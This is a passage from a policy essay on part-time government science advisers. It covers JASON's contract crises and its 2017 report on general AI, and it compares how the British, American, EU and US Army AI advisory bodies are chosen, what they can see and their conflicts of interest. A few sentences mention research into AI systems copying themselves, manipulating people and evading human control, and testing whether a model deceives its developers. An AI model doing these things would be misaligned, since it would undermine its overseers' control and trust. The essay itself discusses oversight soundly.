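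### The "sticking coefficient"

After recruiting scientists from more fields, JASON found it harder to keep them in La Jolla. Members call this problem the "sticking coefficient," physicists' term for the share of atoms that stay on a surface they land on. In 2011 Finkbeiner described it as the group's biggest challenge.

Unlike the founders, many later members run laboratories, with students to supervise and equipment they cannot bring to La Jolla. Some come for only four days a week, so JASON loses six working days from each of them over six weeks. Others skip alternate summers or attend only for particular studies. JASON does not pay enough to solve this attendance problem.

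Members review one another's work less effectively when attendance is patchy. "It can't be done casually," one member told Finkbeiner. A biologist who knows about one part of a question may be worth having for a week, just as Zacharias was happy to have specialists at Hartwell for a day. But Zacharias also had a full-time group, and JASON cannot count on busy laboratory heads to attend full-time.

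The Pentagon put JASON's membership at about 70 in 2026, roughly double Finkbeiner's figure for 2011, although the later count may include senior advisers that hers leaves out. A larger membership can help make up for poor attendance, but twice as many people staying half as long would work the same total number of days and have fewer long arguments.

### DARPA's three candidates

At the start of the 2000s, DARPA still supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and held the contract through which other agencies paid for their studies. DARPA told JASON to admit three people as members. JASON replied that it chose its own members and that the three did not meet its exacting criteria. DARPA answered that JASON could accept them or lose both the money and the contract. JASON refused and lost both.

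DARPA's demand had some justification. An agency that pays for almost half of a group's work might expect some say in who does it, and three people among thirty or forty could hardly have controlled a report. JASON also judged the candidates by its own criteria, and DARPA had no one to appeal to.

JASON was probably sensible to refuse the agency's three candidates, even if they were perfectly good scientists, because its main service is honest criticism. The new members and their colleagues would have known which agency had put them there, and its next director could have asked for three more. JASON would also have had trouble convincing other sponsors that it was independent after letting one sponsor choose some of its members.

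JASON would have shut down if nobody had intervened. After calls and e-mails within the Pentagon, the defense secretary's office asked the research and engineering office, which sat just above DARPA, to "see if it makes sense to retain them." That office thought it did, and JASON had a new contract by June 2002. DARPA and JASON had still not reconciled when Finkbeiner wrote about JASON nine years later.

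Finkbeiner concluded that a government wanting the truth needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you." JASON did show that it would rather lose its largest sponsor than its right to choose members. But it could survive the loss only because other agencies wanted its reports and a more senior office in the same department offered to sponsor it. She also wrote that JASON's position "now seems secure," but eight years later the Pentagon's research and engineering office dropped it.

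### The canceled competition of 2019

By 2019 MITRE managed JASON under a five-year "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract. This kind of contract only sets the terms. Agencies then buy work through separate orders, each of which works like a small contract.

JASON's Pentagon contract was due to expire on March 31, 2019. According to an official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019), the defense secretary's office began seeking a new five-year contract in November 2018, asked for bids and planned to announce a winner in mid-March. On March 28, it canceled the competition and offered a contract for one study instead.

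The research and engineering office, then under Michael Griffin, made the decision. The office refused to discuss it with Aftergood, and even the official who explained the contract did not know the reason for the decision. The Pentagon confirmed to Defense News that it might soon order a study on electronic warfare, but JASON would have to compete with other contractors for it.

Aftergood saw the cancellation as part of a wider move by federal agencies to limit independent scientific advice, and pointed out that the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee. That is plausible, but the office may instead have had only one question it wanted answered and seen no reason to maintain a service that mostly helped other agencies. Each sponsor paid for its own studies, but somebody also had to pay for the group's staff and secure rooms between studies. Whatever the motive, JASON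 had not provoked this break by refusing a demand, as it had in 2002, so it could not undo the break by giving in.

### The NNSA and Congress step in

The NNSA, which maintains the country's warheads, had the most immediate reason to help. Its head, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, told the House hearing on April 9 that JASON was in the middle of studies for her agency. By April 25 the NNSA had published its own request for bids to manage JASON. In June it awarded a $5 million contract, in time for the summer session. According to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*, the contract covered three studies, including the one on plutonium.

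Congress also had reasons to oppose the cancellation. Lawmakers had sometimes refused to renew funding for a nuclear weapons program until JASON had reviewed it, and they had lacked a technical advisory office of their own since closing the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. On May 3, members of both parties and both houses wrote that the cancellation could damage national security. *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that they acknowledged the NNSA's help but were still concerned about the other agencies that relied on the group.

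In a December 2019 defense bill, Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. House and Senate negotiators wrote that they expected it to resemble the old contracts, with the Pentagon's acquisition office managing the group instead of the research office that had dropped it. According to FAS, the bill also called for JASON studies of electronic warfare and of ways to replace the W78, a warhead on the country's land-based missiles.

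The Pentagon was slow to comply. In 2020 the NNSA had to extend its own contract for up to a year while the new arrangement was worked on. The Pentagon requested no money for JASON for fiscal year 2021, although Congress had explicitly told it to use the group "on an ongoing basis." The House added $3 million to cover overhead.

For more than a year, JASON depended heavily on the NNSA, whose weapons work it was reviewing. Its 2019 plutonium assessment suited the agency, which could be read as gratitude, but its 2026 summary was much less helpful to the agency's case for new cores. The dependence was still uncomfortable. The old contract had been valuable because many agencies could order studies, so JASON could more safely disappoint one of them.

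### The contract that expired in August 2026

The Pentagon finally held a competition and awarded MITRE a new contract at the end of February 2021. MITRE was the only bidder, according to *HQ003421D0010*, an entry in HigherGov's commercial database of federal contracts. The Pentagon's announcement, printed in Defense Daily, set a ceiling of just under $47 million and named the acquisition office as the customer, as Congress had wanted. HigherGov lists the research office instead, so it is unclear which office is now responsible for JASON.

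Agencies ordered more work from JASON than the Pentagon had allowed for. By the summer of 2026 they had placed orders worth $52.3 million, on subjects that included satellites, unusual sensors and the aging of plutonium. The orders run from early 2021 to early 2027 and average nearly $9 million a year. GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026) reproduces a notice of March 10 in which the Pentagon said it needed to raise the ceiling on orders.

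The largest order in the public record for 2026 pays for managing JASON. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026) lists it at $7,016,740 for March 1, 2026, to February 28, 2027. The Pentagon moved the last date for placing new orders from March 31 to August 27, which gave it five more months to arrange a successor.

On May 21 it asked possible contractors to declare their interest by early June. The notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, describes a group of about 70 scholars. The contractor would arrange their travel, host at least four meetings a year, prepare proposals for new studies and deliver the final reports. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) adds that the contractor would manage the members' clearances and run a secure facility approved for the most sensitive intelligence. Losing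 a contract is so dangerous for JASON because its members could still meet and choose new colleagues, but they would have no place to read secret papers and nobody to manage their clearances.

The Pentagon wrote that the work had to be unbiased, so it intended to consider only federally funded research and development centers and university-affiliated research centers. Outside organizations run the first kind to do research for the government. The second kind are university laboratories with long-term relationships with the Pentagon. The limit would exclude ordinary consulting companies and defense manufacturers. MITRE could still apply, since it runs several federally funded centers, and so could IDA, JASON's original home.

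The restriction makes sense but solves only part of the problem. A non-profit center has no weapons to sell, so it has less reason to influence what JASON writes. But such centers depend on government agencies for most of their income, and a Pentagon office that wanted to hurt JASON could pressure JASON's contractor. Since only MITRE bid in 2021, the restriction may not exclude anyone who would have competed.

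The defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee reported on June 15 includes a section on modifying JASON's "advisory role" (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Another section would write into law a separate Science, Technology, and Innovation Board at the Pentagon. The full Senate and the House could still change or drop both proposals.

The deadline for new orders passed on August 27, and no award to a successor had appeared in public records by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have extended MITRE's contract again, as it did in the spring, without the change showing up yet. JASON has not closed, because orders placed before the deadline normally continue to their own end dates, and its management order pays for the staff through February 2027. After that, JASON would need a new contract or another extension before the spring meeting, when its members and sponsors usually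 begin to settle the questions for the summer.

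## Part-time AI advisers to governments, 2016 to 2026

Artificial intelligence was one of the newer subjects that agencies brought to JASON. In the summer of 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which dropped the group three years later, asked it whether scientists were close to building a machine with general intelligence. Over the next decade, British, American and European authorities set up their own arrangements for part-time advice on AI. These arrangements differ most in who may serve and what information the advisers can see.

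### JASON on general intelligence

The research office's staff wrote that robots that worked well in narrow settings failed in unpredictable ones, and that the country therefore "must develop the science base" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. JASON responded with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which the Pentagon released to the public. The space for authors' names is blank, so outsiders do not know which members wrote it. The group worked through MITRE as usual, and members received their usual daily pay.

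Seventeen people briefed the members on June 27 and 28 and July 6, 2016. Nine were professors, seven were officials, and one, Peter Norvig of Google, came from a company. David Han, one of the officials, had arranged the briefings for the sponsor. All the briefings were unclassified, and nobody told the members about AI systems that the Pentagon was already developing. JASON concluded that, increasingly, only large organizations with huge data sets and many specialized chips could do leading research, but Google was the only such organization that had briefed it.

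Much of the text explains deep learning, the method behind most recent progress. A deep neural network has many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. To train the network, engineers show it examples with the right answers, measure its errors, and work backward through the layers to adjust each weight slightly. Researchers had these basic elements by the 1980s. JASON attributed the method's sudden success after 2010 to faster chips and larger sets of labeled examples. Between 2011 and 2015, computers' error rate at labeling images fell from 25 percent to about 3 percent, compared with about 5 percent for people.

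The Pentagon asked JASON's members whether the field had made the breakthroughs that a machine with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need to acquire knowledge. They answered, "Generally speaking, no." They wrote that progress was enormous but came one subject at a time. They advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest and to put more into tools that help people do their work.

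The office had also asked about an open letter on the dangers of AI, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed in 2015. JASON replied that the "existential threats" seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It supported this mainly by quoting a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had found no cause to think AI an imminent threat to humankind but were looking only as far as 2030. JASON prides itself on working from first principles, but here it reported what it believed computer scientists thought, without surveying them. At least one of its briefers, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had signed the letter and was already warning about the risks of advanced AI.

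The press made the judgment sound firmer than it was. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* presented a remark about the current state of research as an assurance about the future.

### What JASON got right and wrong

The members' technical judgments have lasted unevenly.

| JASON's judgment in January 2017 | How it looks now |
|---|---|
| The breakthroughs in deep learning "may impact AGI only modestly" | Wrong. The general-purpose models of the 2020s are deep networks, and a single one can write software, discuss a photograph and answer questions in most academic subjects |
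| Performance depends on large sets of labeled examples | True then. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which nobody has to label |
| Only large organizations can do leading research | Right, and far more so now |
| Deep learning is weak on reliability, verification and resistance to attack | Still largely right |
| Policy holds back self-driving cars more than technology does | Too optimistic. Companies needed years more work on rare situations |

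JASON's judgment about self-driving was doubtful even at the time. In a later chapter, the same members warned that military ground vehicles would need at least a decade of hard work, because a car has to cope with snow, old lane markings, careless children and windblown garbage cans.

In its January 2017 report, JASON came close to foreseeing how general abilities would arrive. One of its examples was a street scene with a man playing an accordion. No computer could then discuss whether a passer-by would put money in his tip bag, and JASON thought doing so might take general intelligence. But it added that this was "by no means impossible" for deep learning if someone assembled a data set covering enough of human activity. The text of the internet turned out to be roughly such a data set. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design that made it practical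 to learn from text on that scale. JASON had included a page on "attention", the idea at the transformer's core, but only as a way of making computers look at the interesting parts of an image.

In 2016, JASON estimated that training a neural network took between 10^18 and 10^21 arithmetic operations. Engineers then kept networks small enough to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 chips. The European Union's AI Act now presumes that a model is powerful enough to need special supervision once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, 10,000 times the top of JASON's range.

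This removes JASON's reason for dismissing the fear of extinction, which was that general abilities showed no sign of a revolution. It does not prove that the fear was well informed, since no such catastrophe has happened. JASON had also written that autonomous weapons were not even a small step toward machines that set their own goals. The British government now funds research at its AI Security Institute into how capable AI systems are at copying themselves, manipulating people and evading human control. The Institute's tests do not assume that the systems have goals of their own.

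JASON did what its founders wanted by telling an enthusiastic sponsor that its favorite idea was not ready. Its advice to spend little on AGI was sensible if AGI meant the small academic field of that name. It also told the Pentagon to employ people who understood deep learning and to follow the field closely. Officials who followed that advice would have noticed language models early, but those who remembered only the remark about existential threats would have been badly prepared.

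JASON returned to the subject that year for the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked how AI would shape medicine and public health. The Federation of American Scientists lists the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence for Health and Health Care*, under December 2017. The report covered only uses that could be realized within ten years, a period that is now nearly over.

### The British taskforce and its advisory board

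The British government went further than asking for a report and hired its own researchers. In June 2023 it put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a new unit with an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines and could make decisions quickly without the usual approvals.

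By September the unit had a new name and an advisory board. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced seven members.

| Member | Main post in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, an AI institute |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit; formerly at OpenAI |
| Matt Clifford, vice chair | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First, an investment firm; chair of ARIA, a state research funder |
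| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |

Three of the seven were already full-time officials, so the board served partly to introduce outside experts to the intelligence services. None of the seven worked for a company that built frontier models, but Christiano's center included ARC Evals, one of the outside organizations that the Frontier AI Taskforce enlisted to test models.

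The unit's main strength was its staff. When Hogarth arrived, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his doctorate to take the job. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. At the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the figure at 150 years and said it had tripled the team's capacity in seven weeks. This measure favors older recruits and is a poor guide to skill, but the team did grow. The AI Security Institute, as the unit is now called, had more than 30 technical researchers after its first year. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 and a budget of £66 million a year.

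A few senior people combined the work with a university job. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. Rajkumar's department also borrowed the two founders of a non-profit for a time. These people worked inside the unit, with access to its computers and models, which gave them much more influence over its research than a board seat would have.

In 2023 the leading developers promised early access to their models for safety research. Clifford gave members of Parliament the reasons in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said companies knew too little about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test properly for the worst misuse, and would also be tempted to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but every further month of testing the next model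 would delay its release to paying customers.

Clifford thought governments should at least be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. Testers needed the whole model if anyone could download it, and needed to be able to retrain it if customers could do so on their own data. The British also had what he called logging-free access, meaning that the companies would not use the testers' questions to train future models. Otherwise, questions meant to check whether a model could help make a weapon might train a later model to do so.

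These promises were voluntary, so the institute's access has depended on the companies' goodwill. The institute advertises on its website that it tests models before release and has "privileged access" to how the companies develop them. The board had no power to demand anything, and its advice seems to have stayed private, so it is hard to tell what the members contributed beyond introductions and reputation.

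### Hogarth's shares and Clifford's

Hogarth kept his job at Plural, his venture capital firm, which made conflicts of interest unavoidable. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out what he agreed to. He sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, at their June 2023 value, so he would not gain from any later rise. Anthropic's value has since risen many times over, so this condition probably cost him a lot of money. He also arranged to make no personal profit from his shares in Stability AI, and sold his stake in another company, Faculty, although the department did not require it. He stayed out of Plural's decisions about companies in the institute's field.

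The rules for Clifford were looser at first. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists shares in about forty companies, including Helsing, which makes military AI, and an investment in a Plural fund. He accepted strict conditions in January 2025, when he became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. He could make no new investments in AI, had to leave the room when the discussion touched his finances, and had to stay out of his firm's AI investments until ten weeks after he left the post. In the same terms, the department said it did not expect his vice chairmanship of the institute to conflict with the new post. The detailed conditions applied to his work promoting AI, although the safety board was where he might have learned which companies' models had failed a test.

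Neither man's register of interests lists any pay for the role. It was also not always clear when an appointment ended. Clifford told the MPs on November 8, 2023, that he would return to "private sector life" that Friday, but the department dates his membership of the institute's board from November 3. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed him as the institute's vice chair in January 2026. Hogarth's last listed term ran to December 9, 2025, but the institute's website still named him as chair in June 2026, so the department had presumably extended it.

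The board was still on the website then, and Bengio was its best-known member. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that in August the institute appointed Henry de Zoete, a longtime government adviser on AI, as its director. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) describes a second board with a narrower purpose, set up for the institute's Alignment Project, which gives researchers grants of up to £1 million. Bengio also sits on that board, with the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln and Zico Kolter. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon and a director of OpenAI, so the British have allowed someone with a company post into at least one advisory role.

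### Company heads at Homeland Security

The United States, by contrast, invited the companies to advise it. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the secretary of homeland security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and airports. The order relied on a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt a committee from FACA, the law on open advisory committees.

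Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the board's 22 members in April 2024. Thirteen were heads of large companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. The others came from government, civil rights groups, research institutes and Stanford University, where the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li taught. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat although it was a major developer of AI.

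The plan was to meet about four times a year, far less often than PSAC did. Chief executives have staff to prepare their papers, so the companies' policy teams probably did part of the thinking. Membership brought honor and contacts, and nobody at that level would have joined for a fee.

The obvious objection to the board was that some of its members sold the AI they were advising on. Mayorkas answered that the members understood they were not there to develop business. Including AI executives was also practical, because only they could say what their companies would do, and an agency that wanted a voluntary agreement needed the people who could sign it. But the board could only make recommendations, and it had no right to see or test a model. If Altman and Amodei chose not to mention a problem, the airline executives on the board would have had no way to find it.

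The board's one substantial product was a voluntary framework that the department published in November 2024. It divides responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and public bodies. Developers, for example, should test their models for dangerous capabilities and protect them from theft. The framework was useful to a power company deciding what to ask its suppliers, but it added little to what developers had already promised elsewhere.

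On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all current memberships on the department's advisory committees, citing the misuse of resources. This ended the board, which had existed for less than nine months. Huffman could do this with a short letter because his predecessor had created the board, whereas Nixon had needed a reorganization to abolish PSAC's staff office.

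### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's panel has the firmest legal basis, because the AI Act requires it. Article 68 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to choose experts to help its AI Office supervise general-purpose models. They must have current scientific or technical expertise in AI and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The independence rule would have excluded more than half a dozen members of the Homeland Security board. The experts may not take instructions from anyone, must keep what they learn confidential, and must each file a public declaration of interests.

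The Commission adopted detailed rules in March 2025 and that June opened applications for up to 60 expert positions with renewable two-year terms. Applicants needed a strong research record, and the Commission had to aim for a balance of countries and of men and women. The Commission selects the experts, who may have to tell it that it has overlooked a dangerous model. Unlike JASON's members, they do not help choose their colleagues.

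The panel's experts advise part-time and keep their own jobs, and a professor might reasonably want payment for weeks of work on a difficult evaluation. The Act also lets national authorities call on the panel for their own enforcement work, and it allows the EU to charge them for the help. It leaves the detailed rules on these fees to the Commission. Small countries with few AI specialists gain the most from this service but may also be the most reluctant to pay for it.

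Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union. It can also send one if it thinks a model meets the Act's test for "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, but the company has not declared this. An alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the company.

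The Commission may then open an assessment. It can demand documents from the company, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model through the programming interface that customers use or by examining the source code. It may appoint panel members to do the work. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its tasks, if it can justify the request. Companies that refuse face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

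No other arrangement here gives part-time advisers such a formal role, but each step after the alert depends on the Commission, which is not obliged to act. The experts have no standing access to models, so they will often have to base their suspicions on published research, press reports or their own tests of products on sale. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on August 2, 2026, so an alert before then would have had little force. The Act does not require the Commission to publish alerts, so the public might never know if it ignored one, and the experts' duty of confidentiality would make it difficult for them to protest.

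### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve to serve as part-time advisers. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief and by then an adviser to the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army named their unit Detachment 201, after the code a web server returns when it has created something new.

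Each man was to serve about 120 hours a year, some of it remotely. This is equivalent to 15 eight-hour days, fewer than a PSAC member gave. Reserve pay for so few hours is negligible to people with their wealth. They skipped most of the training that other new officers receive, and they were given a rank that normally takes a career officer more than fifteen years to reach. The Army wanted advice on using technology and on recruiting people who knew about it, and said the four were the start of a larger effort to bring such people into service.

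Critics objected mainly to the officers' employers. Palantir was a major Army supplier, and within two months of the ceremony the Army signed an agreement that let it buy up to $10 billion of the company's software and services over ten years. Meta had just announced that it would develop headsets for soldiers with Anduril. OpenAI received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million three days after the ceremony. No one has shown that the commissions influenced any of this, and such contracts take months to negotiate. But the worry extends beyond contracts, because an officer who helps the Army decide what kind of technology it needs can favor his company's approach without ever seeing a bid.

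The Army replied that the four would have no part in buying decisions and would stay away from work involving their employers. Bosworth said he had accepted his commission in a personal capacity. The law partly supports the Army's position. A reserve officer on active duty only for training counts as a special government employee, the same temporary status that was at issue with Elon Musk and Project Meridian. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute bars such an employee from taking part in a particular matter that affects his own finances or his employer's.

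But the statute covers "particular" matters, such as a contract, a claim or an investigation. It is much harder to apply to general advice, such as a recommendation that the Army buy commercial software instead of writing its own, and the four men were there to give general advice. That recommendation could be worth billions to Palantir and still be correct. Someone would have to judge Sankar's advice on its merits, which is difficult for the Army because it recruited him for knowledge its own people lacked.

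The arrangement also produced no public reports, so outsiders can't compare the advice with the employers' interests. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would have required an ordinary advisory committee to be more open.

### The Pentagon's merged board and the president's council

Both the Pentagon and the White House have recently rebuilt their standing committees. In 2026 the Pentagon merged the Defense Science Board, which dated from 1956, with the Defense Innovation Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The innovation board began in 2016 to bring in ideas from Silicon Valley, and its first chairman was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. The innovation board has the clearest record on AI. In 2019 it proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the Pentagon adopted these five principles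 in February 2020. The merger ends some duplication, but the Pentagon now has one official board to consult instead of two that might disagree. The Senate committee's proposal to write the new board into law would make it harder for a later defense secretary to abolish.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is the descendant of PSAC. Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025, allowing up to 24 unpaid members. Its co-chairs were Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, and David Sacks, an investor who was then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In March 2026 the White House named the first members, who were mostly founders, executives and investors. They included Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD. The physicist John Martinis, who shared a Nobel Prize in October 2025, was one of the few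 members known mainly for research.

Huang and Su had both sat on the Homeland Security board that the same administration had emptied 14 months earlier, so their companies were represented on both bodies. Independent AI researchers such as Li did not get seats on the new council. In the 1960s, critics of PSAC complained that too many of its members were physicists from a few universities. But PSAC's members rarely owned the companies whose products they assessed, whereas several members of the new council own large stakes in their companies.

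## What the cases share, and whether the arrangement fits frontier AI

The advisory bodies differ most in who picked the members and who controlled what they could see and publish.

| Body | Who chose members | Time served | Contracting home | Access | Owner of the report | What ended or threatened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer studies, 1948–57 | The director, from people he knew | 10 to 12 weeks, full time | Usually a university | The sponsor's secrets on one problem | The sponsor | Sponsors who disliked the findings; the Pentagon's own experts |
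| Killian panel, 1954–55 | Killian, with Eisenhower's approval | Five months, often close to full time | Office of Defense Mobilization | Almost all defense and intelligence secrets | The president | It finished its work |
| PSAC, 1957–73 | The president | About 24 days a year, plus panels | None; it belonged to the White House | High-level clearances, special ones for some panels | The president | Public dissent; Nixon's reorganization |
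| JASON, since 1960 | Its own members | Up to eight weeks each summer, plus short meetings | IDA, SRI, later MITRE | What each sponsor provides | The sponsor | Loss of its main contract in 2002 and 2019 |
| British AI institute's board, since 2023 | The government | Not public | Technology department | No right to see models; staff test what companies share | No published advice | Companies could stop cooperating |
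| Homeland Security AI board, 2024–25 | The secretary | About four meetings a year | Homeland Security | No access to models | The department | A new administration |
| EU scientific panel, since 2025 | European Commission | Varies with the task | The Commission's AI Office | What the Commission obtains | The Commission, which need not publish alerts | The Commission can ignore it |
| Detachment 201, since 2025 | The Army | About 15 days a year | Army Reserve | What the Army shows them | No public reports | The officers' employers sell to the Army |

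### What the influential bodies had in common

Advisers who changed a decision nearly always had an official on their side who wanted an answer and could get it to the right person. Jack Gorrie's mobilization board needed the Arctic radar line for its own plans. Trevor Gardner and several CIA officials already wanted the U-2, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary opposed the small nuclear tests that JASON argued against in 1995. Project Vista had no such ally, and its report disappeared. The advisers were less powerful than their admirers claim, because they often gave officials better arguments for what those officials already favored. But the arguments could still be decisive. The officials who liked the U-2 had made no progress until Edwin Land's group took it to Eisenhower.

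The influential groups also knew roughly what the officials knew, as Land's group did and the earlier Air Force panel did not.

They also spent long stretches together. The psychologist Jerome Bruner, who worked on the State Department's Project Troy in 1950, called it "the best club I ever belonged to", according to Holbrow. Members of such a group have time to learn one another's subjects and find one another's mistakes, unlike chief executives who meet four times a year.

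Finally, most of the advisers had other jobs. A professor who offended a sponsor risked only a few weeks' pay, so JASON's members could defy DARPA in 2002 without endangering their careers. A full-time government institute cannot easily offer its staff that freedom.

### Where the cases point in different directions

An advisory group probably cannot have both PSAC's access to the president and the variety of sponsors that helped JASON survive two breaks with the Pentagon.

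JASON's right to choose its own members protected its honesty, but PSAC's members were just as blunt about missile defense and the supersonic airliner, even though presidents appointed them. Presidential appointment did less harm than JASON's members might expect, at least while presidents chose people for their scientific standing.

The cases also support different answers to who should frame the question. According to *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023), JASON's founders wanted officials to describe their concerns and let the members work out what to investigate, rather than hand them specific questions. The memoir adds that this independence later caused friction with sponsors. Lexington's question was too narrow, which hurt the study. The 1995 testing study also had a narrow question but did well, because it addressed the exact decision the government was about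 to make. In 1966 JASON's members had all the freedom their founders wanted, and they designed a barrier that ended up directing more bombing.

Secrecy helped the U-2 because the Soviet Union would have prepared for the plane if the plan had leaked. Secrecy also kept voters from learning for almost five years that JASON had found the bombing of North Vietnam was failing.

### Who understands frontier AI

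In 1950 a physics professor could know as much about radar or nuclear weapons as anyone in the government, because professors had helped invent them. Today most people with comparable knowledge of frontier AI work for the companies that train the models. Much of what they know, such as how they prepared the training data or why a training run went wrong, never appears in a journal.

Frontier AI also suits JASON's methods less well. Richard Blankenbecler could show on paper how an enemy would defeat a missile defense. Nobody can calculate from published equations whether a particular AI model will deceive its developers, so finding out requires experiments on that model.

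Still, some of the expertise is outside the companies. Universities have specialists in cybersecurity, biology, statistics and experimental design, all relevant to testing AI. Some non-profits work almost entirely on such testing. METR, which began as the testing group ARC Evals, announced on its website in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Many people are also willing to serve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for its latest AI safety fellowships, though presumably few of them could audit a training run.

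The best argument for using such people part-time is that the government has difficulty hiring them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* notes that federal hiring rules make it hard to recruit top technical staff quickly and to keep them. The armed services had much the same problem in 1948 and used summer studies to get around it.

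A group of professors could probably judge whether an AI company's tests support its claims. It would be worse at noticing which tests the company had left out, unless some members had recently worked at an AI company. JASON dealt with a similar gap in 1995 by including four veterans of the weapons laboratories. But AI changes faster than warheads do, so an engineer who left an AI company two years ago may already be out of date.

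### Salaries and shares

People who have recently left an AI company often own shares in it. Suppose an adviser holds $1 million in shares and earns $1,200 a day for 30 days, or $36,000. If his advice lowered the share price by 4 percent, he would lose $40,000, more than his fee. Few Cold War advisers faced a financial conflict like this, though some consulted for defense companies.

A government could require advisers to sell their shares, as the British did with Ian Hogarth's shares in Anthropic. The rule is fair, but it costs the most for people with the largest holdings, who often joined the companies early and know them best. They could instead keep their shares and brief the members without writing the report, as visiting specialists did at Hartwell.

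Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that outside evaluators should be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, and evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

In practice, the evaluators are not all clearly independent of the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and which Anthropic would pay directly for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. One of OpenAI's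 four assessors was Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models and had reportedly turned down an offer to be bought for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, since Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

### Six days at OpenAI

When the Navy wanted advice on submarines, it owned the data and could show them to anyone with a clearance, but a government that wants advice on frontier AI does not own the model weights, training data or incident logs. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access.

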